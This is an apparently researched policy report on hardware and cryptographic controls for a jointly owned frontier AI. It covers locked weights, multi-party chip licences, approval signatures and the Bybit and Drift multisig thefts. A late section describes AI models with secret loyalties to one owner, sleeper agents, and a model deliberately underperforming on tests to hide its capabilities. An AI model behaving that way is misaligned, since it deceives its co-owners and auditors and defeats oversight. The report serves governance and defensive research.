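*OML*, by Cheng, Contente and colleagues, proposes "open, monetizable and loyal" AI, which aims to keep the weights locked while the model is running. Owners could publish a model that works well only on inputs they have authorised. The existing version, OML 1.0, offers a weaker protection called "next-day security", in which the owners detect unauthorised use and punish it afterwards.

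*Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) describes a scheme in which a host posts a deposit and agrees to get a signed permission for every question it puts to the model. Before handing over the model, the owners train it to give particular answers to thousands of secret questions, known as fingerprints. Inspectors posing as ordinary users then ask these questions. If the host's service gives a secret answer without a signed permission for that question, the host forfeits some or all of its deposit.

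The fingerprints are fairly robust to further training on other material, which can make a model forget them. When Oh and colleagues paired questions and answers at random, fewer than 100 fingerprints survived this training, but about 4,000 survived with their improved method. Each fingerprint works only once, though, because the inspection reveals it to the host, which can then train the model to forget it.

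The larger weakness is that the model can run without permission. Inspectors can test only a service they can access, so they would never test a government's private use of the model. A deposit also would not deter a majority that expects to gain far more by taking the AI. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that although payment can be enforced after the fact, owners who want to prevent unsafe or unethical uses may need to do so in advance.

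*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes ADALOC, a method that disables a model by removing a small set of its most important weights, which then serve as the key. Without them, a model's score on an image test with 100 categories fell to 1.02 per cent, about the same as guessing. Later updates change only the removed weights, so the owner can send users a new key without sending the whole model again.

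The tests covered six image and language models, and the language models were all BERT-type models, which classify text rather than write it. The tests also limited the data a thief could use to repair the model. A majority owner might have the original training data and a data centre, so it could perhaps retrain the missing weights cheaply. More fundamentally, anyone who receives the key once can restore the whole model and keep it. ADALOC therefore has the same permanent-access problem as ordinary encryption, and the owners would still need an enclave to protect the restored model.

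### Which could protect a frontier model today?

| Approach | Can the host read the whole model? | What tests have shown | Usable for a frontier model now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key release to an enclave | Not unless it breaks or fakes the enclave | 1–20 per cent slower in most tests; models up to 397 billion weights | Yes, if the founders trust the chips and their custody |
| Multi-party computation | Not without enough colluding parties | Seconds to minutes per token at 7–13 billion weights | No |
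| Fully homomorphic encryption | Yes in most systems; no if the weights are encrypted too | 25–95 seconds to read a short prompt at 8 billion weights | No |
| Layers divided among owners | Not without the other owners' blocks | 3 per cent slower at 1 billion weights, in simulation | Perhaps, but weak against large coalitions |
| Signed permission for each question | Yes | About 4,000 fingerprints survive further training | Yes, but only to detect misuse of a public service |
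| Key made of missing weights | Yes, once it has the key | Near-random accuracy without the key, on small models | Untested |

Only enclaves keep the weights from the host and run fast enough for a frontier model, but they depend on hardware in the host's possession. The founders could reduce that dependence by also dividing the model's layers between countries. Suppose half of the layers ran in enclaves in the United States and half in enclaves in Japan. If the US government broke into the enclaves on its territory, it would get only half of the model and would have to retrain the rest. If a message takes a tenth of a second to cross the Pacific, each conversation could run at no more than about five tokens a second, although the machines could handle many conversations at once. Japan could also stop the AI by switching off its half, so the founders would have to decide whether they wanted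 a second host with a veto.

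## Can chips be made to refuse work that too few parties have approved?

Locking the weights doesn't stop an owner with enough chips and engineers from training a replacement. The other owners would also need some control over the chips, so that a large training run could start only after enough owners had approved it with their signatures.

### A start switch with several keys

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) proposed that several parties share control of the "start switch" for large training runs. Chips and their software would begin a job only when every party had signed it. Within one country, the signers might be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Sastry and colleagues compare this to the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until several authorised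 people take part in unlocking it.

They call the idea speculative and think only extreme circumstances might justify it. Requiring approval from several parties makes it harder for one party to impose a huge risk on everyone else. But it also gives every party with a veto enormous power over a technology, and well-intentioned vetoes have blocked useful progress in other fields.

Under the regulation described in Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, companies would first notify their government of a planned run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need permission, as they already do for a rocket launch. Countries without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips. According to Ansari (2026), *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Belfield also describes a version in which all the parties must approve each large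 run cryptographically. Belfield expects only a few companies to be capable of such runs, and only once or twice a year, so signing for them would take the owners far less time than approving engineers' daily requests for the weights.

Ansari reviewed 20 proposed ways of governing AI through hardware and rated multi-party control of training runs "speculative", the lowest of four feasibility ratings. No prototype existed as of April 2026. Ansari lists four open questions: how to manage the keys, what to do when a signer doesn't respond, who chooses the signers, and how much delay the approvals would add.

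Threshold signatures and resharing largely answer the question about keys. Waiting for approval shouldn't matter much at the start, since a day's delay adds only about 1 per cent to a three-month run. But large runs often stop and restart after hardware faults, so an approval should cover the whole run, up to a stated amount of computation, rather than each restart. The founders can treat silence as refusal if they have enough spare signers to cover a few absences. Choosing the signers is a political problem that better circuits won't solve.

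### A licence that runs out

A host that controls a data centre can block an order telling its chips to stop. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, therefore conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires, known as an operating licence. If the host cuts the connection, no new licence arrives, and the chips stop when the current one expires.

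Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, designed a small circuit called a security block to enforce such licences. Each AI chip would contain thousands of these blocks, all working independently:

1. The block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it to the licence issuer, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The issuer signs the number and sends back the signature as a licence.
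3. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit.
4. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or directing data.

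The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. Even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new number matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10^25.

Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, and a whole licence-checking block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

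Petrie recommends that several independent parties jointly control the issuing key, but leaves open how they should decide whom to license. *Resourced Authority* (2026) argues that whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority, so a threshold among stakeholders would be central to the design.

A threshold signature suits Petrie's blocks because its single public key can stay the same when the key-holders change. If the manufacturer instead built in nine separate keys, the founders couldn't replace a signer until they replaced the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) assumes that AI chips last about three years, so a signer whom the others no longer trust could remain in place for up to that long.

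However, each block needs its own licence. A data centre with 100,000 chips and 10,000 blocks per chip would need a billion signatures for every renewal, or nearly 12,000 a second if licences lasted a day. The founders' servers would have to sign automatically, and officials would step in only to withhold approval. Under a six-of-nine rule, if four founders permanently lost their shares of the key, every chip would stop for good once its allowance ran out. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places, and issuing licences that last for days in case the network fails.

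A lapsed licence could also slow the chips instead of stopping them. In a scheme from RAND that Ansari describes, chips fall to 1 per cent of their normal performance. 100,000 chips would then do the work of 1,000, making it impractical to train a leading model but perhaps still possible to run one. Ansari compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that restricts chip features.

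Petrie (2024) estimated in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that manufacturers could add licences to existing AI chips within a year by changing the firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. The H100 appears to have the necessary security features, but licences added this way would be more vulnerable to physical attack than licences built into new hardware.

A basic licence of either kind controls whether a chip works but can't restrict what the chip is used for. The founders could use it to shut down a data centre, but once they had licensed the chips to run an approved model, the host could use the same chips to train a different one.

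### Locking new weights as they appear

Even when a training run is approved, whoever runs the cluster could keep an unencrypted copy of the weights. Model locking addresses this by having the chips encrypt the weights before they leave the hardware.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests giving chips their own private keys and encrypting a model so that only chosen chips can load it. The founders could combine this with threshold decryption:

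1. Before training, they create a joint public key, with the private key existing only as shares.
2. Whenever the training chips save a copy of the weights, they encrypt it with a new file key.
3. The chips encrypt that file key twice, once for themselves, so that they can resume after a fault, and once with the founders' joint key.
4. When training ends, the chips erase the weights and their own keys. Six founders must then cooperate to recover the file key and send it to the chips they have approved for running the model.

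If the chips work as intended, nobody ever has an unencrypted copy of the model to steal. The founders can also test the model inside the locked system before deciding whether to release it. But a thief who extracted a chip's private key could read everything encrypted for that chip, so the chips would need strong physical protection.

Petrie and colleagues describe a related arrangement that might appeal to smaller founders. A developer could let another state run a locked model indefinitely and in private on that state's own chips, without letting it copy the model or remove the safeguards. If every founder had a locked model like this, the host couldn't cut the others off from the AI by closing its data centres to them.

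### Putting a guard processor beside each chip

The hardware has to track what the chip is doing to distinguish an approved training run from an unapproved one. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are designed to do this. Petrie and colleagues propose putting each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee" processor that monitors all data entering or leaving the chip. This processor can encrypt data, sign statements about the chip's work, and block work that breaks its rules. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

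States would need to trust the guarantee processors, so the design would be open for anyone to inspect. Aarne and Petrie also suggest a version for rival blocs in which each bloc builds its own processor and the device locks if the two processors' outputs differ. To protect the part that compares the outputs, the blocs could put it inside two nested enclosures, one made by each bloc.

Guarantee processors measure the computation in a training run by attaching signed receipts to its intermediate results. Suppose the founders require approval for training runs above 10^27 operations, the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty. One group of chips performs 4 × 10^26 operations and passes the partly trained weights to another group, which performs 5 × 10^26 more. The receipts then total 9 × 10^26 operations. The next group can perform another 10^26, after which its guarantee processors block the run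 unless they receive an approval with enough signatures.

A developer could try to avoid the limit by training several smaller models separately and combining them in a system that sends each question to the most suitable model. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the chips could not easily detect this. They expect such a system to be less capable than a single large model trained without the restriction, so regulators could partly compensate by setting a lower limit.

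The chips could require a licence for any use, or only for large training runs. The rules could require signatures from one government in an agreed group, from a majority, or from all of them. If one signature is enough, the governments can shut down a chip only if they all refuse to license it, which protects users from a hostile majority but makes dangerous projects harder to stop.

### Who can change the rules?

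Whoever can rewrite the rules on the guarantee processors can remove every other safeguard. Under Aarne and Petrie's compromise, described earlier, every approver must sign a change, but a majority can extend the current rules before they expire. The approvers would probably be a few major states or groups of states, and the manufacturer would install their public keys during assembly. Each update might last three months.

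Requiring every signature stops one bloc from using the rules to pursue its own political goals. It also lets the approver least worried about a danger decide how strict the rules can be, and adding approvers is likely to make this worse. Smaller states could share one approver's seat, giving them some influence without a veto each.

Expiry forces users to install new rules. Without it, a state could leave the old version on its chips while everyone else accepted tighter limits. Aarne and Petrie worry especially about an approver that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. If a majority couldn't extend the existing rules, that approver could refuse every update until they expired, leaving its rivals with no working chips.

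Approvers can also abuse the power to extend rules. Suppose nine approvers agree on stricter rules, but five of them also secretly sign an extension of the old ones. Those five can then use the old rules in some of their data centres while the other four follow the new ones. Chips running under the old rules can't detect that new ones exist. If an extension needed only one signature, one approver could do this alone.

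Aarne and Petrie consider several remedies. The scheme could require more signatures for an extension, but a smaller group could then block it. Chips could report which rules they were running, although a cheating state might claim to have lost some of its chips in transit. Or each approver could keep its signing key in a device that numbers every signature and refuses to sign two updates covering the same period. The last idea still needs research, but it seems the most promising because it would prevent approvers from signing conflicting updates.

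### Votes or vetoes?

The founders of a shared AI might prefer to change the rules by k-of-n voting, as they do for other major decisions. Aarne and Petrie object that a bloc could pass rules against a rival's chips, a risk for any state without enough votes to block them. The bloc might also threaten such rules to make a leading state share its AI technology. Aarne and Petrie say that blocking takes n − k votes, but it takes n − k + 1. With nine votes and a threshold of six, a state with three votes could still lose to the other six.

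Their argument for voting depends on states not knowing which of them the rule would eventually restrain. In MacAskill's project, however, the founders could predict this fairly well. The United States would start with most of the votes, so it would have an obvious reason to insist on its veto. The smaller founders would average less than 2 per cent of the votes each and could block a change only with help from others.

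The restricted fallback would make losing a vote less serious, because a state that rejected new rules could revert to it. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. The fallback could allow any computation on a small cluster of chips, as long as the cluster's outside connection was too slow for it to join a larger cluster. It could also allow specific jobs that the approvers had signed as safe, such as running a particular model with its safeguards in place.

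If the approvers signed most popular models in this way, many chips could serve the public without a current licence. But users might refuse later changes to the fallback, so a mistake in it could be permanent, such as signing a model that seemed safe but turned out years later to be dangerous. Even with a good fallback, Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept being indefinitely shut out of developing leading models.

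The founders could also limit which rules can be adopted later. A ban on rules that disadvantage a particular state would address the main objection to voting, but such a ban is hard to define in terms a chip can check. A rule that restrictions may only be loosened is easier to enforce, because the designers can let users choose whether to install updates, and users would accept only those that gave them more freedom. But users could also refuse updates that fix security flaws, and the founders couldn't add restrictions when they discovered a new danger.

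A one-way rule could make sense if the founders started with very strict limits after a serious accident and relaxed them as they learned more. It seems too risky as a general rule for an AI whose abilities are growing quickly.

### When would a state break the agreement?

Aarne and Petrie model an agreement between two major powers, either of which could secretly defect and restart a race for better AI. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and use three other quantities:

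- U(W) is the value of winning the race.
- P(doom) is the chance that the race causes a catastrophe for both powers.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the first power to defect would win, if there is no catastrophe.

Losing is worth zero, as is a catastrophe. Neither power gains by defecting as long as

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. The condition becomes 1.5 × 0.9 × P(W|D) < 1, so the agreement is stable if the first defector's chance of winning is below 0.74. The table applies the same formula to other cases.

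| Value of winning | Stable below this chance of winning if the risk of catastrophe is 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Between two evenly matched powers, the first to defect should have at least an even chance of winning. If winning is worth three times as much as cooperating, none of the risks in the table is high enough to make the agreement stable.

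If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, defecting isn't worthwhile even for a power that is sure to win. Aarne and Petrie put the threshold for P(doom) at 1/U(W), where U(W) is the value of winning, but their own condition gives 1 − 1/U(W). If U(W) is 4, the risk has to exceed 75 per cent, not 25 per cent.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, and that this could make defection more tempting. If losing is worth 0.3 in their main example, the threshold falls from 0.74 to about 0.68.

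The model also gives a rough estimate of how tempted the majority owner in Forethought's plan would be to defect. If the United States is entitled to 52 per cent of the AI's value and could get all of it by defecting, successful defection is worth about 1.9 times as much as cooperating. With a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, the United States would gain by defecting if its chance of success was above about 58 per cent. The other founders could reduce the temptation by offering it a larger share or by using the chip controls to make defection less likely to succeed.

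Having the chips enforce the rules may not always make cheating less tempting. If the chips only report what their owners do, a state that discovers cheating can immediately use its own chips without restriction. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that gets around the controls may be the only one with unrestricted chips. Its rivals have to find their own way around the controls or get an update that frees their chips, and the cheating state may be able to veto that update.

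If this raises the first defector's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.9, the expected value of defecting in the main example rises from 0.81 to about 1.2, so breaking the agreement becomes worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that monitored rules would probably be more stable than enforced ones, except where cheating for even a few hours could bring a decisive advantage, which they don't currently find plausible. But under a monitored agreement, once one side cheats, both have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready for a dangerous race.

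One problem with enforced rules is that they could still bind the other parties after one has escaped them. Supermajority voting would fix this. If one of nine founders found a way around the controls, the other eight could sign an update that freed their own chips, since they would need only six signatures. If the rule required unanimity, they would need the cheating founder's signature too. The founders would still have to detect the cheating quickly and keep an emergency update ready.

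### One signature for all the world's chips

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a simpler control in his post *d/acc* (January 2025). Industrial AI hardware would include a secure chip that needed a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI became dangerous, to give people more time to prepare. Buterin would support this only if he became convinced that legal liability for harm wasn't enough.

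The same signatures would work on every device, so the three bodies couldn't authorise one without authorising them all. By contrast, each of Petrie's licences is tied to a random number from one security block, so the issuers can refuse to license a particular owner. Buterin wants to prevent such selective treatment because he fears governments would exempt their own militaries from a pause.

A universal signature would be much less useful for dealing with a founder that broke the rules of a shared project. The other founders could stop the host's chips only by stopping their own and everyone else's in the world. They could instead use one signature for all the chips in the project. A shutdown would then stop every founder's chips, so none could be singled out, but chips outside the project could keep running.

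Requiring all three signatures also makes accidental shutdowns more likely. If each body had an independent 1 per cent chance of missing its weekly signature, the chance of at least one shutdown in a year would be about 79 per cent. A two-of-three rule would cut this to about 1.5 per cent, but it would let two bodies keep the chips running over the third's objection.

Buterin also suggests optionally having the chips require proof that the signatures were published on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter. If flexHEG chips had the same requirement, approvers couldn't secretly extend the old rules, because the chips would reject any unpublished extension.

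He regards the whole scheme as temporary, since a task that needs a supercomputer today may need only a laptop in five years. This matters less to the owners of a shared AI if they mainly want to stop one another from gaining a lead in the most advanced models, which will probably still need large data centres.

### What exists in 2026

Ansari's ratings suggest that the simpler parts of these schemes are much closer to use than the multi-party ones:

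| Control | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Legal duty to report large training runs | Currently deployable |
| Chip licences built on existing commercial security features | Near-term |
| Chip licences that resist a state with physical access | Requires research and development |
| Off-switches built into chips | Requires research and development |
| FlexHEG reports about a chip's work | Requires research and development |
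| Remote disabling of chips | Requires research and development; politically speculative |
| Multi-party control of training runs | Speculative |

A "near-term" control needs engineering but no fundamental research. Ansari considers remote disabling politically speculative because many states would refuse to let one authority switch off their chips. Sharing that authority among several countries might make it acceptable, but nobody has worked out in detail how this would work. States may therefore need shared authority over disabling, the least developed part of the technology, before they agree to the rest.

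Development would also be slow. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to build on-chip controls, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. If the companies had started in April 2026, the controls would come into wide use sometime between late 2031 and 2034. AI could speed up the design work, but companies would still have to manufacture the chips and replace the old ones.

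*WADJET* (2026), published in November, after Ansari's review, presents an architecture and experiments for authorising whole jobs on field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure. A multi-party start switch would also have to authorise whole jobs, but on thousands of much larger chips at once.

US lawmakers have so far focused on giving their own government more control. A bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It covers models that cost at least $100 million to train and sets fines of up to $20 million a day, according to James's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (2026). If a shared AI ran in the United States, such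 a law would let one government department stop it without the other founders' consent, but it wouldn't help those founders stop a run that the US government wanted to continue.

Congress is also considering the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill. It would require ways to check the location of advanced chips so that smugglers can't divert them to China. The industry's trade association has called the requirements potentially infeasible, but a congressman who supports the bill says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

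*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which applies to chips that companies export, or transfer within foreign countries. It would therefore cover the smaller founders' imported chips but not those installed in the United States.

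## Can the key-holders know what they are approving?

A chip that checks signatures will start any training run that enough key-holders have signed, including one they have misunderstood. They sign a string of digits and have to learn what it stands for from another source, usually a screen.

### Tying an approval to one action

Key-holders approve a training run by signing a hash, a short fingerprint of its data and code like the one an enclave reports for its program. They can't sign the files directly because these may fill thousands of disks.

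Suppose a training configuration has three settings: 40 thousand chips, 90 days and data set number 7. A toy hash could multiply the first number by 31, add the second and keep the remainder after dividing by 1,009, then repeat the step with that remainder and the third number. The first step gives 40 × 31 + 90 = 1,330, which leaves a remainder of 321. The second gives 321 × 31 + 7 = 9,958, which leaves 877. The founders sign 877. If an engineer later swaps in data set 8, the chips compute 878, find no signatures for it and do not start.

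With this toy hash, the engineer could swap in a run of 89 days on data set 38 unnoticed, because it also gives 877. With a real hash such as SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The configuration can also contain the hashes of the training data, the code and the starting weights, so one signature covers every byte of them.

*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) applies this method to AI agents, which carry out tasks using their own tools and credentials. Each approver signs the hash of one action on their own device. Before acting, the machine checks that enough different people have signed with different keys, that all of them are on the approved list, and that they signed the same action under the same voting rule. If any check fails, the machine does not act. The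 proposal is an individual's draft submitted to the body that sets internet standards, and it has no formal standing there.

A signed hash proves that enough keys approved these exact settings and that nobody changed them afterwards, but not that the approvers saw an accurate description or that the resulting model will be safe or loyal to all its owners. Schrock warns that passing the checks doesn't prove that the approvers understood what they approved.

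Schrock points out that rebuilding a secret from enough key shares shows only that somebody combined them, not that several people reviewed an action. Founders who use a six-of-nine key to unlock the weights should therefore also sign a statement of why they are unlocking them.

In the September 2026 version of Schrock's draft, each approver signs a hash of the previous approver's finished signature, so the signatures have to be collected in order. Earlier versions also claimed to prove the order of approval, but each approver signed a hash of the previous approver's request, so someone could prepare all the requests in advance and collect the signatures in reverse. The new version still doesn't show that anyone looked at the earlier approval.

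### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. A multisignature scheme protected the money, and the thieves got the signatures they needed from Bybit's real signers.

At least three people had to approve each transaction, which they did through Safe{Wallet}, a widely used web application. According to the forensic firm Sygnia, whose findings DL News reported, the attack began when North Korea's Lazarus Group compromised the machine of a Safe{Wallet} developer. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct what followed:

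1. The attackers altered the web page so that it worked normally until one of Bybit's signers prepared a transfer from this particular wallet.
2. The page then saved a copy of the real transfer and sent a different transaction to the signer's device.
3. Once the signer had approved, the page restored the details of the real transfer, so the next signer would also see the one they expected.
4. When they had three signatures, the attackers submitted the transaction themselves.

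The transaction looked like a transfer of zero tokens, but it made the wallet run a small program with the wallet's authority. That program replaced the code that controlled the wallet, and the attackers then emptied the wallet.

Rivas and colleagues infer that the signers' web pages showed the intended transfer. The signing devices received the altered transfer, but in a form that people can't easily read. The most important difference was a setting of 1 where an ordinary transfer has 0. Even someone who spotted it might have approved the transfer, because Bybit had intentionally signed a similar transaction on 14 January.

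A higher threshold would have made little difference, since every signer relied on the same page. Suppose the nine founders of a shared AI each used different approval software, and each program had an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least six were corrupt would be about 0.00006, as in the earlier estimate for stolen keys. If all nine founders used the same program, the chance would be 0.1. In Forethought's plan, the United States would run most of the project, so it would probably also supply the screens on which the other founders read what they were voting for.

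### Approvals that did not expire

In a second large theft, on 1 April 2026, thieves took about $295 million from the trading platform Drift, according to Drift's *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026). Earlier estimates were $280 million in Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (2026) and $285.3 million in BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026). Any two of the five members of Drift's Security Council could change the platform's settings with immediate effect.

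BlockSec concluded that the attackers used phishing or misleading requests to get two members to sign, without stealing their keys. Drift said only that the attackers had "likely" used social engineering or misrepresented the transactions, in a statement quoted in *Why the Drift Protocol Hack Changes Everything About Web3 Security* (Collins, 2026). In preparation, people posing as a trading firm had approached Drift's contributors at a conference, met them in several countries over the next six months and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. According to The Record, they also urged one contributor to download an app that may have been malicious. Drift says the security firm Mandiant confirmed that the attackers were affiliated with North Korea.

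Transactions on Drift's blockchain normally expire within minutes of signing. The attackers used a feature that keeps a signed transaction valid until someone cancels it. By 23 March they seem to have had the two approvals they needed. Four days later Drift changed its council's membership, which happened to invalidate both, but by 30 March the attackers had collected enough approvals again. On 1 April they used these to take control of the platform and made 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes.

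An approval to release an AI's weights would be dangerous if it stayed valid indefinitely. A host could collect six signatures in March and use them in June, after tests had shown that the model could help people make weapons. Every approval should therefore have an expiry date, and any change to the list of approvers should cancel unused approvals.

It's harder to say how long an approval should last. Schrock's default allows 15 minutes between the first signature and the last, which nine governments would rarely manage. A week would be more realistic, but it would give an attacker a week to try to compromise the remaining signers. The times written in the approvals could also be false, so expiry again depends on a clock that the host can't tamper with.

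After the theft, Drift decided to delay critical changes and send alerts while they are pending. A delay gives deceived approvers time to notice the deception, but this helps only if somebody can still cancel the change. Under a six-of-nine rule, the founders could let any four key-holders cancel during the wait, since four could have blocked the decision. A week's delay before publishing weights would do little harm, but an emergency shutdown should take effect at once.

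### A second screen

Drift's new rules also require signers to use devices kept only for signing and to check each transaction outside the main signing interface. Collins proposes a standard for this check on Ethereum. The signing device would show a single hash, and the signer would compute the expected hash on a separate device and compare the two. Collins thinks it is useless to tell people to be more careful when, without the hash, they would have to check 20 pages of digits.

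This would probably have exposed the swap at Bybit if the signers had worked out the expected hash from their own record of the transfer. It does less against a request that is misleading from the start, because if a trusted colleague asks for a signature on a harmful transaction, both devices will show the same hash. Another proposed standard would translate transactions into plain language using descriptions that each project supplies, but signers would then have to trust whoever wrote the descriptions.

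Translation gets harder when one instruction contains another. Rivas and colleagues found that the format Bybit's wallet used could display the outer transaction readably but not the operation inside it. A training configuration has the same problem on a much larger scale. A screen can show the hash of the data set that the run will use, but the founders can't tell from the hash what is in the data. Their own staff would have to inspect the data and code beforehand.

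Schrock notes that a dishonest coordinator could also give founders different descriptions of the same action while every signature remained valid, and recommends showing each approver what the earlier ones decided. If each founder also signed a hash of the description on their screen, the founders could compare hashes before the action went ahead and keep any false description as evidence.

Limiting what any one approval can do could reduce the damage from a mistake. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit's wallet was far more flexible than necessary. A wallet built only for transfers could have shown readable requests and would have lacked the function the attackers used. For a shared AI, a request to start the model should not be able to change the list of approvers or the behaviour rules, whatever is hidden in its details. Software could also reject requests that break fixed policies before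 anyone sees them.

### A model that secretly serves one owner

Even with perfect screens, the founders would know only what goes into a training run. An insider who shapes the data or code could produce a model that serves him, even if the founders hold every vote properly and every hash matches.

Forethought calls this a secret loyalty. Like a human spy, the model appears to serve its institution but works for someone else. Executives are again the most likely culprits, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary could also be responsible. In April 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty unnoticed, because this required a lot of technical work and the deception that models could learn at the time was easy to discover. It expected both obstacles to shrink as AI took over AI research. A chief executive could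 then have AI systems do the work, with few people left to watch them.

An AI model that helps to build its successor could also pass on a loyalty. The founders might examine every file used to train their third model without knowing that the second, which wrote much of the code, was already loyal to someone else. They would therefore need to start auditing with models built before the first one they consider important enough for a vote.

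Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Forethought leaves open whether finding a secret loyalty will always be harder than creating one. Auditors could still fail for practical reasons. Their own AI might be weaker than the project's, or the project might not show them enough of the training data or the model's internal workings. A secretly loyal model could also deliberately do badly on tests to hide what it can do.

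Forethought recommends that auditors examine the model, its training data and its code, and that several independent groups test its behaviour. For co-owners, this means a charter that gives each founder's auditors access before the vote. Such access makes it harder to keep the weights locked. One compromise would be to let auditors run agreed tools on the weights inside an enclave and take away only the results.

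Having several teams helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each team has a 50 per cent chance of finding a loyalty that is there. Four independent teams would find it about 94 per cent of the time, but four teams with the same method and blind spots would find it only half the time. Extra teams also raise more false alarms. If each team wrongly flags a clean model 10 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of four independent teams does so is 34 per cent. The founders should agree in advance what happens after an alarm, or an owner who wants to block a model for other reasons will be tempted to find something suspicious.

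### Checking the build and the answers

Founders can check ordinary software by rebuilding it. Two teams separately build the program from the approved source code and compare the hashes. If the build process is repeatable, different hashes mean someone has changed something. This check would suit the program that handles the weights inside an enclave, since it's small enough for each founder to rebuild.

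Rebuilding a model would mean paying for the whole training run again. A cheaper check is to save the model at regular intervals, record the hash of each saved copy, and then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of training. If an insider tampered with 10 stretches out of 1,000, repeating 5 per cent of all the stretches would catch the tampering about 40 per cent of the time. For a 95 per cent chance, the founders would have to repeat about 26 per cent, which would be expensive. The chips would also have to do the arithmetic in exactly the same order, or the repeated stretches would produce slightly different weights even without tampering.

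Repeating the training reveals departures from the approved plan, but if the loyalty comes from data the founders approved, an honest repeat will reproduce it.

Once the model is running, the founders also need to know that the host is using the approved weights. Anthropic's 2026 project on tracing outputs to weights addresses this problem. In principle, the host could record every question and answer, and the founders could rerun a random sample on the approved model. If the host had used a different model for 1 per cent of the answers, a sample of 500 would include at least one 99.3 per cent of the time. The check would miss a substituted answer if the approved model gave the same one. A host could also leave its private uses out of the record, and an approved model with a secret loyalty would pass every time.

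### Too many requests

All these checks take time, and AI agents could make far more requests than the engineers who need access to the weights do. At two minutes each, 200 requests would take an approver nearly seven hours.

Schrock warns that adding approvers can make review worse, because nobody in a large group feels that their own decision matters. Suppose each of nine founders reads one request in 20, signs the rest by habit, and refuses nine in ten of the harmful requests they read. Each founder then refuses 4.5 per cent of harmful requests. If the founders act independently, the chance that at least six sign a harmful request is above 99.9 per cent. If they all read every request, that chance falls to about 1 in 16,000.

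The founders could make better use of the few who do read requests by letting a single signed objection pause a request for discussion. The inattentive group would then stop 34 per cent of harmful requests instead of almost none. Schrock's draft includes signed refusals, which would record who objected. An objection should cause only a short delay, though, or every founder would have a veto.

Schrock also recommends recording when each approver received a request, opened it and signed it. A signature two seconds after opening suggests that the approver didn't read the request, and the machine could reject it. But these times normally come from whoever runs the approval system, so the founders could not fully trust them. An approver can also open a request, wait five minutes and sign without reading it.

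Key-holders may also be asked to restart an agent that has stopped itself. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) describes an agent that halts when its monitoring fails and has no authority to restart itself. The agent's software assembles a record of what happened, and a person signs both the record and a decision to resume, refuse or recalibrate. A stricter version requires k of n people to sign. In Fernandez's tests of a two-signature rule, all 2,000 attempts to restart an agent using only one captured key failed.

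Fernandez acknowledges that a key-holder can still validly sign a malicious decision. Another weakness is that the evidence comes from the system under investigation. The signature prevents anyone from altering the record later, but if the software assembled a false record, the approvers would be in much the same position as Bybit's signers.

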